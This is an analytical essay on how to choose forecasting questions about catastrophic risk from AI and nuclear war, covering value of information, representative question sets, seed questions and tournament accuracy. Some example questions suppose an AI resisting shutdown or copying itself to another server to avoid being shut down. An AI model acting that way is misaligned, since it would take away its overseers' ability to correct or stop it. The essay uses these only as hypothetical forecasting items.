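| The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

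Each side's best question is whether people like themselves will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable, but the question leaves that evidence unspecified. Such changes of mind also don't persuade the other side. One sceptic said of the alignment researchers, "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating".

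The remaining differences follow from the two sides' arguments. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because it is hard to kill everybody, so they wanted to know about lethal technologies. They also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, and would change their minds if a system demonstrably did so. The concerned group already expected powerful AI to be dangerous unless somebody solved alignment, so they wanted to know how alignment research was going. The median probability of a theoretical solution to alignment was 5% in both groups. Such a solution would lower the concerned group's median risk forecast to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

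McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar pattern. Their superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harm, while their experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and alignment. But all the experts were worried about the risk and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so it is unclear whether the groups' preferences came from their views of the risk, their training or something else. The collaboration has nearly the same problem because only two of its sceptics were domain experts.

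Rosenberg and colleagues write that the two sides' top cruxes do not overlap, apart from the questions about peers. This is true when the questions are ranked by raw VOI. When they are ranked by VOI as a percentage of the maximum, the METR question comes second for the sceptics and is also among the concerned group's top questions.

Several popular topics made poor questions. The median member of each group would not change their forecast at all after learning whether the US economy had grown by 4% a year to 2030, whether the government required AI companies to test models before release, or whether AI had become a partisan issue.

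### How far the best crux would narrow the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues paired each of 11 sceptics with each of 11 concerned participants, calculated every question's VOD for each of the 121 pairs, and ranked the questions by median VOD. The METR question was the strongest convergent crux. Its ten-minute and one-hour versions, counted together, were the best question for 49 pairs, while the runner-up was best for seven. The METR question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement for the median pair.

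The organisers gave that pair the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2% and would stay close to that whatever METR finds. Yael puts it at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% after a "yes" or 19.4% after a "no". Blake gives a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, so the compromise probability of a "yes" is 22.2%.

Rosenberg and colleagues say this would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. They seem to have calculated that figure by reducing the gap in points by 5.35%, although that percentage comes from the logarithmic measure. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the best question they found would bring the pair only about one percentage point closer.

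The reason is simple once one ignores Blake, whose forecast hardly moves. The expected narrowing is then

$$(q_a - w)(a_1 - a_0) = (0.315 - 0.222) \times (30.5 - 19.4) \approx 1.0 \text{ percentage point}$$

The first factor is how much higher Yael's probability of a "yes" is than the compromise probability, and the second is how much the answer matters to her. For a much better crux, the pair would have to disagree more about what METR will find, or the answer would have to matter more to Yael.

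The expected narrowing also depends on a probability that neither Yael nor Blake believes. At Yael's own 31.5%, it is practically zero, since her future forecasts average out to her present one. At Blake's 15%, it is nearly 10%, because Blake expects Yael's forecast to fall.

The groups would not converge on a middle estimate either. If METR finds none of the three abilities, the median concerned participant's risk estimate falls from 25% to 22.8%. If it finds all three, the median sceptic's estimate rises from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gives that result only a 1% chance.

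The same arithmetic explains the strongest divergent crux, the question about alignment researchers, which was the concerned group's favourite near-term question. It would widen the median pair's disagreement by 10.33%. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not change her forecast in either case. Riley thinks the reassuring answer is 20% likely and Claire thinks it is 1% likely, so the compromise between their probabilities puts most of the weight on the answer that makes Riley more worried. On the METR question, by contrast, the sceptic gives the reassuring answer the higher probability.

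A question can divide two camps without helping to resolve their disagreement about catastrophic risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the median sceptic gave 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Yet learning the answer would widen the median pair's disagreement by 5.34%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

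### Contested questions and important ones

VOD favours contested topics by construction, because a question on which both camps give the same probability cannot score above zero. A theoretical solution to alignment, for example, would cut the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk by nine tenths, but the two camps' median probabilities for it are the same, and its median VOD is −1.95% of the maximum. An organiser who kept only convergent cruxes would drop this question, along with any warning sign that everybody already takes seriously.

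The organisers report both VOI and VOD. They also list "red flags" and "green flags", which are events that would greatly raise or lower a group's forecast, however unlikely those events are. For the sceptics, one red flag is a pair of AI disasters of increasing size by 2030, which would raise their median forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. Separate lists work well when there is room for them, but an organiser who can ask only five questions still has to choose between settling the disagreement and detecting danger early.

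VOD is also higher when forecasters move closer together, whether or not they move closer to the truth. If a "no" from METR lowers Yael's forecast to 19.4%, that drop raises the score even if the models have hidden their abilities.

### Whose disagreement it is

The scores depend heavily on who takes part. The organisers recruited from the two ends of the range, so their results are weak evidence about disagreements between people who put the risk at 3% or 5%. Even within these groups, changing the pair can reverse the result. One question was whether a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car by 2030. This question would reduce the disagreement by 2.8% for the median pair but increase it by 10.4% for Yael and a sceptic called Flint, because Flint thinks such a robot is 75% likely and would not be alarmed by it, while Yael thinks it is 33% likely and would be alarmed.

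Critics of the 2022 tournament had complained that it lacked people who could argue well for the danger, and that participants had too little time to absorb the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recruited a small group with strong advocates on both sides. This was a fair test of those complaints, but it made the rankings noisy. When the organisers drew repeated random samples of the participants' answers, they found that many questions were not reliably better than others.

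More time also changed the answers. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that the pair of growing AI disasters would raise their forecast to 37%. After an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's initial forecast. Individual answers to that version ranged from 6% to 90%.

One problem is that people imagine different events when they read the same criteria. If a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture an AI that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless glitch that meets the criteria. They would then give different conditional forecasts even if they would react the same way to any particular event. Rosenberg and colleagues think tighter wording would reduce this problem but not remove it.

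### Disagreements that no event before 2030 can settle

The two groups agreed about more of the distant future than their headline forecasts suggest. The median probability that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

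Someone who expects the danger to take centuries will learn little about it from the next few years. The groups also differed on what counts as good evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference may come more from the positions themselves than from temperament, since anyone predicting a break with history has to argue from theory. The institute would like to see whether the same people reason this way in other debates.

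The organisers offer several explanations for the weakness of their cruxes. One is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Another is that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. This second argument is weaker, because two people can agree completely about what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen, and they may then stay far apart until the question resolves. In the organisers' own example, one person is at 1% and another at 40%, and they would agree almost entirely once they knew whether AI had transformed the economy by 2030.

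The researchers concede that better questions may exist and have invited readers to find some. They did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might change a sceptic's view much more than any single surprise. They are also exploring a measure of how far one camp would move if the other were right about a crux's probability. This would avoid relying on a compromise probability that neither side believes.

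Most of the questions resolve by the end of 2030. The concerned group's median forecast gave a 25% chance that METR or a similar group will have found all three abilities by then, while the sceptics' gave 1%. The result will favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1 if this happens, and the sceptics' by only about 1.3 to 1 if it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how strongly being right about 2030 should count as evidence of being right about 2100.

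## Representativeness and what the chosen questions stand for

Forecasters' accuracy on questions about AI in 2030 is evidence of their accuracy on extinction by 2100 only if the 2030 questions resemble the extinction question. Organisers rely on a similar assumption when they conclude from a few dozen questions they picked themselves that superforecasters are accurate or that experts worry about alignment. They are treating the chosen questions as a sample of a larger population of questions.

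An organiser who wants a representative set of questions has to specify what it should represent. If she wants to know how informative her candidate pool is as a whole, she needs a representative sample of that pool. If the survey is meant to reflect experts' concerns, its topics should match what experts worry about, including worries that nobody has written a question about yet. If she plans to trust the forecasters who score best, the questions need to resemble the situations in which she will rely on those forecasters.

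A set can do well on one of these standards and badly on the others. Twelve questions drawn at random from a website will roughly represent the website's questions, but they reveal little about experts' concerns if hobbyists wrote them. A shortlist of the most informative questions may suit experts and still misrepresent the pool it came from. McCaslin and colleagues had forecasters rate 13 questions carefully, of which only two were random picks from their own pool, included as a check.

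### Two pools of questions about AI

McCaslin and colleagues compared the topics of their 75 questions, which came from interviews, with those of 265 questions about AI from public forecasting platforms. All but 12 of the platform questions came from Metaculus and Manifold Markets. One of their four topics, "acceleration," covers AI capabilities and investment, such as whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years. Another, "AI harms," includes questions like whether AI systems used by major companies will cause two disasters within five years, each with at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

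The table shows how an organiser would divide twelve questions to mirror each pool, and how she would divide them if she only wanted an even spread.

| Topic | Platform pool | Twelve in proportion | Interview pool | Twelve in proportion | Even twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 48% | 6 | 36% | 4 | 3 |
| Social, political and economic | 33% | 4 | 24% | 3 | 3 |
| Alignment | 12% | 1 | 20% | 2 or 3 | 3 |
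| AI harms | 7% | 1 | 20% | 2 or 3 | 3 |

The set with six questions on acceleration is representative of the platforms, and the even set is more diverse. In the representative set, a single question has to stand for every kind of harm AI might do, so if respondents misread it, the organiser learns nothing about harms. The even set has three questions on harms, but it includes only three on acceleration.

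The even set can also give a false picture of the pool. Suppose a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.10 on acceleration, 0.15 on social questions, 0.20 on alignment and 0.30 on harms. Her average over the even set is 0.19. If the organiser instead weights each topic by its share of the platform pool, the average is

$$0.48 \times 0.10 + 0.33 \times 0.15 + 0.12 \times 0.20 + 0.07 \times 0.30 = 0.14$$

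Pollsters make the same correction when they interview extra members of a small group. An organiser can therefore ask a diverse set of questions and still estimate a representative average, as long as she picks them at random within each topic. But the estimate for harms will depend on only three questions.

The percentages are based on topic labels, and many questions have more than one. The 265 platform questions have 396 labels in total, and 72% of the questions deal at least partly with acceleration. A question about a misaligned model that kills people would count towards both alignment and harms, so twelve questions can cover more than the table suggests.

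### What each pool over-represents

McCaslin and colleagues' pool of platform questions over-represents what a self-selected crowd enjoys forecasting. Users choose which questions to forecast, and the popular ones tend to interest people for their own sake. The most popular AI questions in the comparison included ones about AI-made films, chess and robot football. Questions about capabilities are probably also easier to write, because benchmarks have published scores. The researchers kept only questions that would resolve in 2027 or later and, on Manifold, only those with at least 50 traders.

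The interview pool over-represents people who are worried about AI. The researchers found their 21 experts through their funders, their own networks and referrals from those contacts. Thirteen put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median expert in the 2022 tournament had said 3%. To balance the group a little, the researchers added three superforecasters who put the risk below 10%. Interviewers also usually asked for increasingly strong signs of danger at three successive dates, so an expert who followed these instructions would mostly name bad news. Fifteen of the 21 experts named signs related to alignment, and ten named concrete harms.

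The gap between 7% and 20% for harms shows that the platforms neglected what these experts cared about. McCaslin and colleagues did not expect their sample to represent AI experts in general, and did not need it to, because they were testing a method. They also suggest that governments which mainly track capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals. That follows only if the worried experts are right about what matters. The sceptical superforecasters in the same study rated the question about deep learning revenue, a typical acceleration question, as the second most informative of those resolving by 2030.

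Matching the topic shares would not be enough to represent the experts' concerns, because questions on the same topic can be about different things. One of the researchers compared 31 ideas about alignment from the interviews with the existing platform questions. The platforms had 47 questions labeled as alignment, but these mostly or completely covered only two of the ideas and mostly or completely missed 17. The biggest gaps concerned AI systems that seek power and developers' own views on alignment work.

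An organiser who wanted to represent AI experts' concerns could draw names at random from a defined list, such as everyone who published at the main machine learning conferences in the past two years, and ask each person the same neutral question about what might happen. This would give her a fair picture of common concerns. But if only one expert in 200 has noticed a particular danger, a set of twelve questions chosen in proportion to the answers would leave it out, even if that expert is right.

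### Sampling situations as well as people

Measuring accuracy involves a different sampling problem, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik described in the 1940s. Psychologists chose their subjects carefully but tested them on whatever tasks were convenient. Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, quotes Brunswik's complaint that researchers who studied how people judge one another typically had "a pitifully small ecological N". They recruited many judges but gave them very few people to assess.

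Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which experimenters define the environment they want to draw conclusions about and sample situations from it, just as they sample people from a population. He tried this in 1944 with a student in Berkeley. Over four weeks, an experimenter followed her through her daily routine, stopped her at random intervals, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, report that the experimenter did this in 180 situations. Brunswik could then say how well this student judged sizes in her ordinary life, but he learned little about other people.

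Forecasting tournaments tend to have the opposite weakness. Suppose organisers average the scores of $n$ forecasters on $k$ questions, to estimate how accurate such people are on questions of that kind. If we ignore the noise in individual answers, the variance of their estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{k}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ measures how much people differ in their average scores, and $\sigma_q$ how much questions differ in difficulty. If these are 0.05 and 0.15 (invented values), the standard error (the square root of the variance) with 169 people and 38 questions is 0.025. Recruiting ten times as many people would only reduce it to 0.024, while asking ten times as many questions would reduce it to 0.009. The formula assumes that the organisers drew their questions at random, which they almost never do.

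Research on overconfidence shows how much the choice of questions can matter. In a typical study, people say whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants and how sure they are. When they say they are 100% sure, they are right only about 80% of the time. Hoffrage and Hertwig (2006), in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, explain how the choice of questions could produce this result. Someone who knows only that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports may guess Atlanta for that reason. Among the 50 largest American cities, this clue points to the larger city 60% of the time, so if she says she is 60% sure, she will be well calibrated on random pairs of these cities. But quiz writers like pairs where the obvious clue is misleading, and on those she will look overconfident.

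In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting tested this explanation. On random pairs of German cities, people were on average 70.8% confident and got 71.7% right. On a non-random set of questions, they were 66.7% confident and got 52.9% right. Juslin and colleagues later reviewed 130 data sets and found average overconfidence of 9% on selected questions and 1% on representative ones. They found that difficulty did not explain the gap, although critics had argued that selected questions are harder and that people are overconfident about anything hard.

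Like the quiz writers, organisers of surveys on catastrophic risk look for uncertain, contested questions. Such questions can have a high VOI or VOD, which is a good reason to choose them, but experts' accuracy on them may be a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary questions.

A researcher who samples questions at random must still choose the population to sample from. Hoffrage asked Austrian students about random pairs of American cities. Students who saw cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants were 70.7% confident and got 72.3% right, while those who saw cities with more than 400,000 were 73.6% confident and got 61.5% right. Each group had only ten students, but the result fits the theory, because the students recognised more of the big cities and recognition was a less reliable clue among those cities. A researcher could find good calibration or marked overconfidence depending on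 where she set the minimum population. "Questions about AI" and "questions about AI that would alarm an expert" are also different populations, and a forecaster could do well on one and badly on the other.

Brunswik also objected to experiments that combine every value of every variable, because some of the combinations never occur in life. Robin Hogarth, who urged economists to learn from Brunswik, warned that researchers can only generalise from abstract tests to "abstract realities". In one study, livestock experts judged hypothetical pigs from descriptions of eleven features and used at least nine of the features. Two months later, the same experts judged photographs of real pigs and used fewer than three. Hoffrage and Hertwig acknowledge that other studies have found little or no difference between realistic and artificial cases. Still, if organisers ask for forecasts in all 16 combinations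 of four cruxes, some of these scenarios will probably be so strange that the answers are a poor guide to how anyone would react to real news.

### Seed questions

Some risk analysts give more influence over the result to forecasters with better measured accuracy. In Roger Cooke's method, experts answer the study's target questions as well as seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. The organisers then weight each expert's answers to the target questions according to that expert's performance on the seed questions.

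Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the chance that a pandemic kills more than 1% of humanity by 2050. Ana says 2% and Ben says 20%, so a simple average is 11%. If Ana does much better on the seed questions and earns a weight of 0.9, the combined forecast is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. With other seed questions, Ben might have earned the 0.9, and the combined forecast would be 18.2%. The organisers' choice of seed questions could therefore change the headline estimate almost fivefold, even if Ana and Ben's pandemic forecasts stayed the same.

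The method's results depend on whether the seed questions require the same knowledge as the target questions, and researchers disagree about how often they do. Bolger and Wright note that this resemblance affects which experts organisers should choose and how to combine their answers. Supporters of weighting can reply that a test with imperfect seed questions is better evidence than reputation. This argument is strong when volcanologists have forecast last year's eruptions and the target is next year's, but weaker for human extinction, because nobody knows which past questions resemble it.

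Specialists can forecast better than generalists on one topic but not on a closely related one. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. If an organiser had used the border questions as seeds to weight forecasters, she would have given the specialists no extra weight on nuclear weapons, even though they were more accurate on that topic.

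Some seed questions are only distantly related to the target questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, criticises current tests of such systems for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. It also notes that even superforecasters' skill does not necessarily carry over from one domain to another.

Bolger and Wright mention Wilson's suggestion that short-term forecasts could serve as seeds for longer-term ones. Organisers would then have to wait only a few years to learn whose forecasts for the rest of the century to trust. The 2022 tournament asked the same people about both the near and the distant future, so it allows a partial test of this.

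### The first 38 answers from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports how accurate participants were on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These were the questions with early deadlines, so they are not a random sample of the 172. They concern bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

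Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The next table shows the average probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
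| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH in a separate experiment, which Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023.

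Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million.

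Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both groups were far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm, but not the trend algorithm.

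For every long-run risk that the Forecasting Research Institute examined, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk by 2100 was close to zero and not statistically significant.

### How much the mix of questions explains

Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate on this particular mix of topics, and the tie depends a good deal on that mix. Experts gave a higher probability to all four AI outcomes, while the superforecasters' medians were closer to the truth on both climate technologies. If the organisers had asked only about AI benchmarks, they would probably have reported that experts forecast better, and if they had asked only about hydrogen and carbon capture, they would have reported that superforecasters do.

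The mix also helped the simple algorithms. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving variables whose trends continued. If ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns 3% to each, and the no-change algorithm assigns zero. The chance that none of them happens is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, in which case the algorithm gets a perfect Brier score. If even one happens, the algorithm's squared error on it is 1 and the forecaster's is 0.94, which puts her ahead over all ten. The algorithm therefore beats her about three times in four, although her expected score is better.

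An algorithm that always predicts "no catastrophe" would have an excellent record until the first catastrophe, so its success in the tournament is no reason to rely on it for the risks the tournament was about. It would presumably have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, where even forecasters who expected progress underestimated it.

Algorithms do not always forecast slow-moving variables better than experts do. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues chose such variables to give forecasters "a sporting chance" over long periods. McCaslin and colleagues, summarising that work, say that experts were more accurate over 25 years than a simple extrapolation of base rates on at least some types of question. Three years may be too short for knowledge of slow changes to make forecasts more accurate.

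It is harder to say how much the mix of questions explains the lack of a link between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs. Someone who forecasts the price of hydrogen well may have no special insight into whether AI will cause extinction, so one would expect a weak correlation with such varied short-run questions. A small, noisy sample could also hide a real link. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction. If half of the variation in the short-run scores was due to luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. The result is therefore evidence against a strong relationship but not against a modest one.

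On AI alone, the experts were both more accurate and more worried than the superforecasters. This is suggestive, but it compares only two groups, and they differ in many ways besides their views on AI. The result also depends on how skill is measured. In the same tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk, so weighting people by that skill would have lowered the reported estimate.

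Better seed questions for catastrophic risk are difficult to find. Questions about rare disasters resemble the ultimate question most closely, but low forecasts score better on both until a disaster happens. Scores on AI benchmarks change quickly enough to show who expected the change, but a high score on a mathematics test is a very different outcome from extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with a record of how well each type of forecaster does. It describes extending such records to long-range questions as an open problem.

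The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Some are closer to the ultimate questions, such as whether nuclear weapons will have caused significant casualties and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave Bostrom's affirmation a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who do not.

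## Diversity of coverage across risks, people and time

An organiser who takes the questions with the highest VOI may fill her survey with versions of the same idea, so she needs to judge each question by what it adds to the others.

### What a second question adds

The invented forecaster from earlier gives AI-caused extinction a 2% chance. Crux A, whether an AI accident will kill more than 10,000 people by 2035, would remove 6.6% of her uncertainty. In this example, the pool also contains two other questions. One is a copy of A that uses another organisation's death count. The other is crux D, whether a company will report that an AI model copied itself to another server to avoid being shut down. She thinks D is 20% likely and would raise her extinction forecast to 5% if it happened, which gives D 4.7% of maximum VOI.

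A ranking puts A and its copy in the first two places. To value a pair of questions together, the organiser averages the forecaster's entropy over all four combinations of answers:

$$\text{VOI}(C_1,C_2)=H(p)-\sum_{c_1,c_2}P(c_1,c_2)\,H\big(P(U\mid c_1,c_2)\big)$$

| Pair | Sum of the separate scores | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and its copy | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| A and D | 11.2% | 11.1% |

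If the two death counts always agree, the copy adds nothing. D scores lower than the copy but adds almost its full score.

The second row assumes that A and D are independent given the outcome. In futures that end in extinction, learning the answer to A would not change the probability of D, and the same holds in futures that do not. Under this assumption, a pair can never be worth more than the sum of its parts:

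$$\text{VOI}(A,D)=\text{VOI}(A)+\text{VOI}(D)-I(A;D)$$

The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits. Here it is 0.0002 bits, because a 2% risk of extinction makes the two events only slightly dependent.

Tetlock's clusters of early warning signs apply the same idea without the calculation. The signs in a cluster should correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with each other. Karger and colleagues add that a cluster should predict better than a single sign because it is less noisy. But the two correlation requirements conflict at the extreme, since two signs that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other.

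Two questions can be informative together even when neither is informative alone. Suppose two rival states each have an independent 50% chance of building a working missile shield. If exactly one has a shield, the chance of war is 20%, because that state can attack without fearing retaliation. Otherwise there will be no war. The overall chance of war is therefore 10%. Learning whether one particular state has a shield leaves the forecast at 10%, so each question alone has a VOI of zero. Learning both answers moves the forecast to either 20% or zero, which removes 23% of the uncertainty. If war were certain whenever only one state had a shield, the two answers would remove all of it. Tetlock's rule would reject both questions because neither is correlated with war.

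### Greedy selection

There are about 17 million ways to choose five questions from a pool of 75, too many to compare. With greedy selection, the organiser instead starts with the question with the highest VOI, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the set's VOI. Choosing five questions this way takes 365 comparisons.

Greedy selection comes close to the best possible set when returns diminish, meaning that a question never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Suppose the best five questions would together remove 30% of the uncertainty. Since the five together could close this 30-point gap, at least one of them must close at least a fifth of it, and the first greedy choice does at least as well. By the same argument, each later choice closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap. After five choices, at most 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the gap remains, so the greedy set removes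 at least 20% of the uncertainty. For longer lists, the guarantee falls towards 63% of the best set's value.

Returns diminish when all the cruxes are independent of each other given the outcome, but not in the missile shield example. There, an organiser who selects questions greedily would pass over both because neither looks useful alone. She can partly avoid this mistake by treating an obvious pair as a single candidate.

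Getting the numbers is a bigger obstacle, because each pair of questions needs forecasts for four scenarios and a set of five needs them for 32. If the organiser assumes that the answers are independent given the outcome, she can calculate the joint forecasts from the single ones by multiplying likelihood ratios. The forecaster's odds of extinction are 1 to 49. A "yes" to A multiplies them by 4.3 and a "yes" to D by 2.6, which gives a forecast of 18% if both happen. But rapid AI progress could make both events more likely even in futures where humanity survives, and the second "yes" would then be weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

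### Quotas or joint information

Most organisers use a simpler method, dividing the subject into categories and taking a few questions from each. This needs no conditional forecasts, and outsiders can easily see what the survey covers.

Sorting questions into categories only roughly prevents duplication. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a question about investment in AI and one about AI's share of working hours belong to different categories, but a collapse in demand for AI would lower both numbers. Two questions in the same category can also be largely unrelated. Category quotas can therefore force an organiser to drop a useful question from a crowded category and keep a less useful one elsewhere.

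Selection by joint information has the opposite weakness, since it depends entirely on what the forecasters already believe. If nobody in a small group has thought about a particular route to disaster, every question about it will score near zero and the greedy method will never choose one. A quota reserves a place for such questions. Quotas also suit surveys with several audiences, because joint information is always about a single ultimate question, and a set of questions optimized for one about AI is of little use to an official who worries about pandemics.

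An organiser can combine the two methods by reserving one place for each category she considers essential and filling it with the question from that category that adds most to those already chosen. She can then open the remaining places to questions from any category.

Either method can only choose from what the pool contains. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, shows how broad a pool can be, with questions under 13 headings. Several are conventional, such as the speed of progress in capabilities, safety and alignment, regulation, military uses and public opinion. Others are easier to forget, including the effects of deliberately slowing AI down, AI's influence on catastrophes that do not involve a takeover, and the harm that people worried about AI might do by getting things wrong.

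The list rates each question from one to three stars for importance and sorts the three-star questions by use. Some suit forecasting tournaments, some need rough estimates or longer research, and some are requests for data collection. Others look like forecasting questions but may be impossible to resolve, and the list suggests asking a forecasting group for its opinion on these anyway.

Questions can overlap even when a list has many headings. Under capabilities, five questions concern scores on the exam benchmark MMLU, and fourteen ask for parameters in a single model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Some overlap with other subjects is useful. The list includes a question on whether China will invade Taiwan, because most chips for advanced AI come from Taiwan. Nuclear experts care about the same event for a different reason, so one question could serve two surveys.

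### What moved forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

Williams and colleagues put that question to experts in their first nuclear survey, which covered possible causes of catastrophe and ran from March to May 2024. The 110 experts gave a median 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045. The median was 1% among the 41 superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

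The researchers began with 14 interviews. They chose people with long and varied experience, based in India, Pakistan, Russia, Australia, Japan and the United States, and looked for cruxes on which experts were likely to disagree. They asked each interviewee to imagine that by 2030 their estimate of the risk had risen a lot, and to say what had happened. Then they asked the same about a large fall, which is more balanced than asking only for signs of danger.

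Two researchers then went through the transcripts, picked out possible cruxes and grouped them by topic. One topic, "diplomatic crisis", included severed relations, an accidental missile launch between India and Pakistan, and an American withdrawal from its alliances. For the most common topics, the researchers wrote a long list of forecasting questions. They chose from it based on how well each question captured the core of its topic, how clear and resolvable it was, and how much it diversified the final set. Applying the last criterion amounts to greedy selection by judgement. However, because they started with the most common topics, a danger that only one interviewee mentioned was unlikely to reach the long list.

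The final survey had questions for all participants on 14 general topics, including nuclear tests, new nuclear states, arms control, cyberattacks on command systems and the vulnerability of submarines. It also had questions about four regional rivalries. For each event, participants estimated the probability that it would happen by 2030, and the probability of a catastrophe if it did and if it did not.

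The next table gives the median expert's answers for some of these events. A conflict counts here if it causes more than 500 deaths in a calendar year. The last column is a rough calculation from the medians, starting from a 5% risk. It could differ a good deal from the median of individual scores.

| Event by 2030 | Probability | Forecast of catastrophe multiplied by | Percentage of maximum VOI |
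|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 6.4% |
| Conflict between Russia and a NATO member other than the US | 10% | 3 | 4.2% |
| Conflict between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 | 2.1% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| A state deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon, other than in a test | 1% | 4 | 0.7% |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
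| A non-state group acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 2 | 0.1% |
| A nuclear weapon detonates by accident | 1% | 1 | 0% |

The question about a deliberate detonation concerns the most alarming event but is far from the most informative, because experts think the event so unlikely. Ranking questions by score alone can also select ones that overlap. Two of the top three concern war between Russia and NATO, and a war with another member would probably draw in the United States. An organiser with room for three questions might learn more by replacing one of these two with the question about Iran, despite its lower score.

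Superforecasters mostly agreed about which events mattered. They would multiply their forecasts by 6.7 after a deliberate detonation and by 1.9 after an invasion of Taiwan. But the median superforecaster would not change their forecast after a conflict between India and Pakistan.

Many events left the median participant's forecast unchanged, which Williams and colleagues call perhaps their most striking finding. These events included summits between rivals, another North Korean nuclear test, a terrorist attack in India that India blamed on Pakistan, a return to a nuclear deal with Iran, more detectable submarines, and an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first. An organiser planning a follow-up could reasonably drop several of the questions about them.

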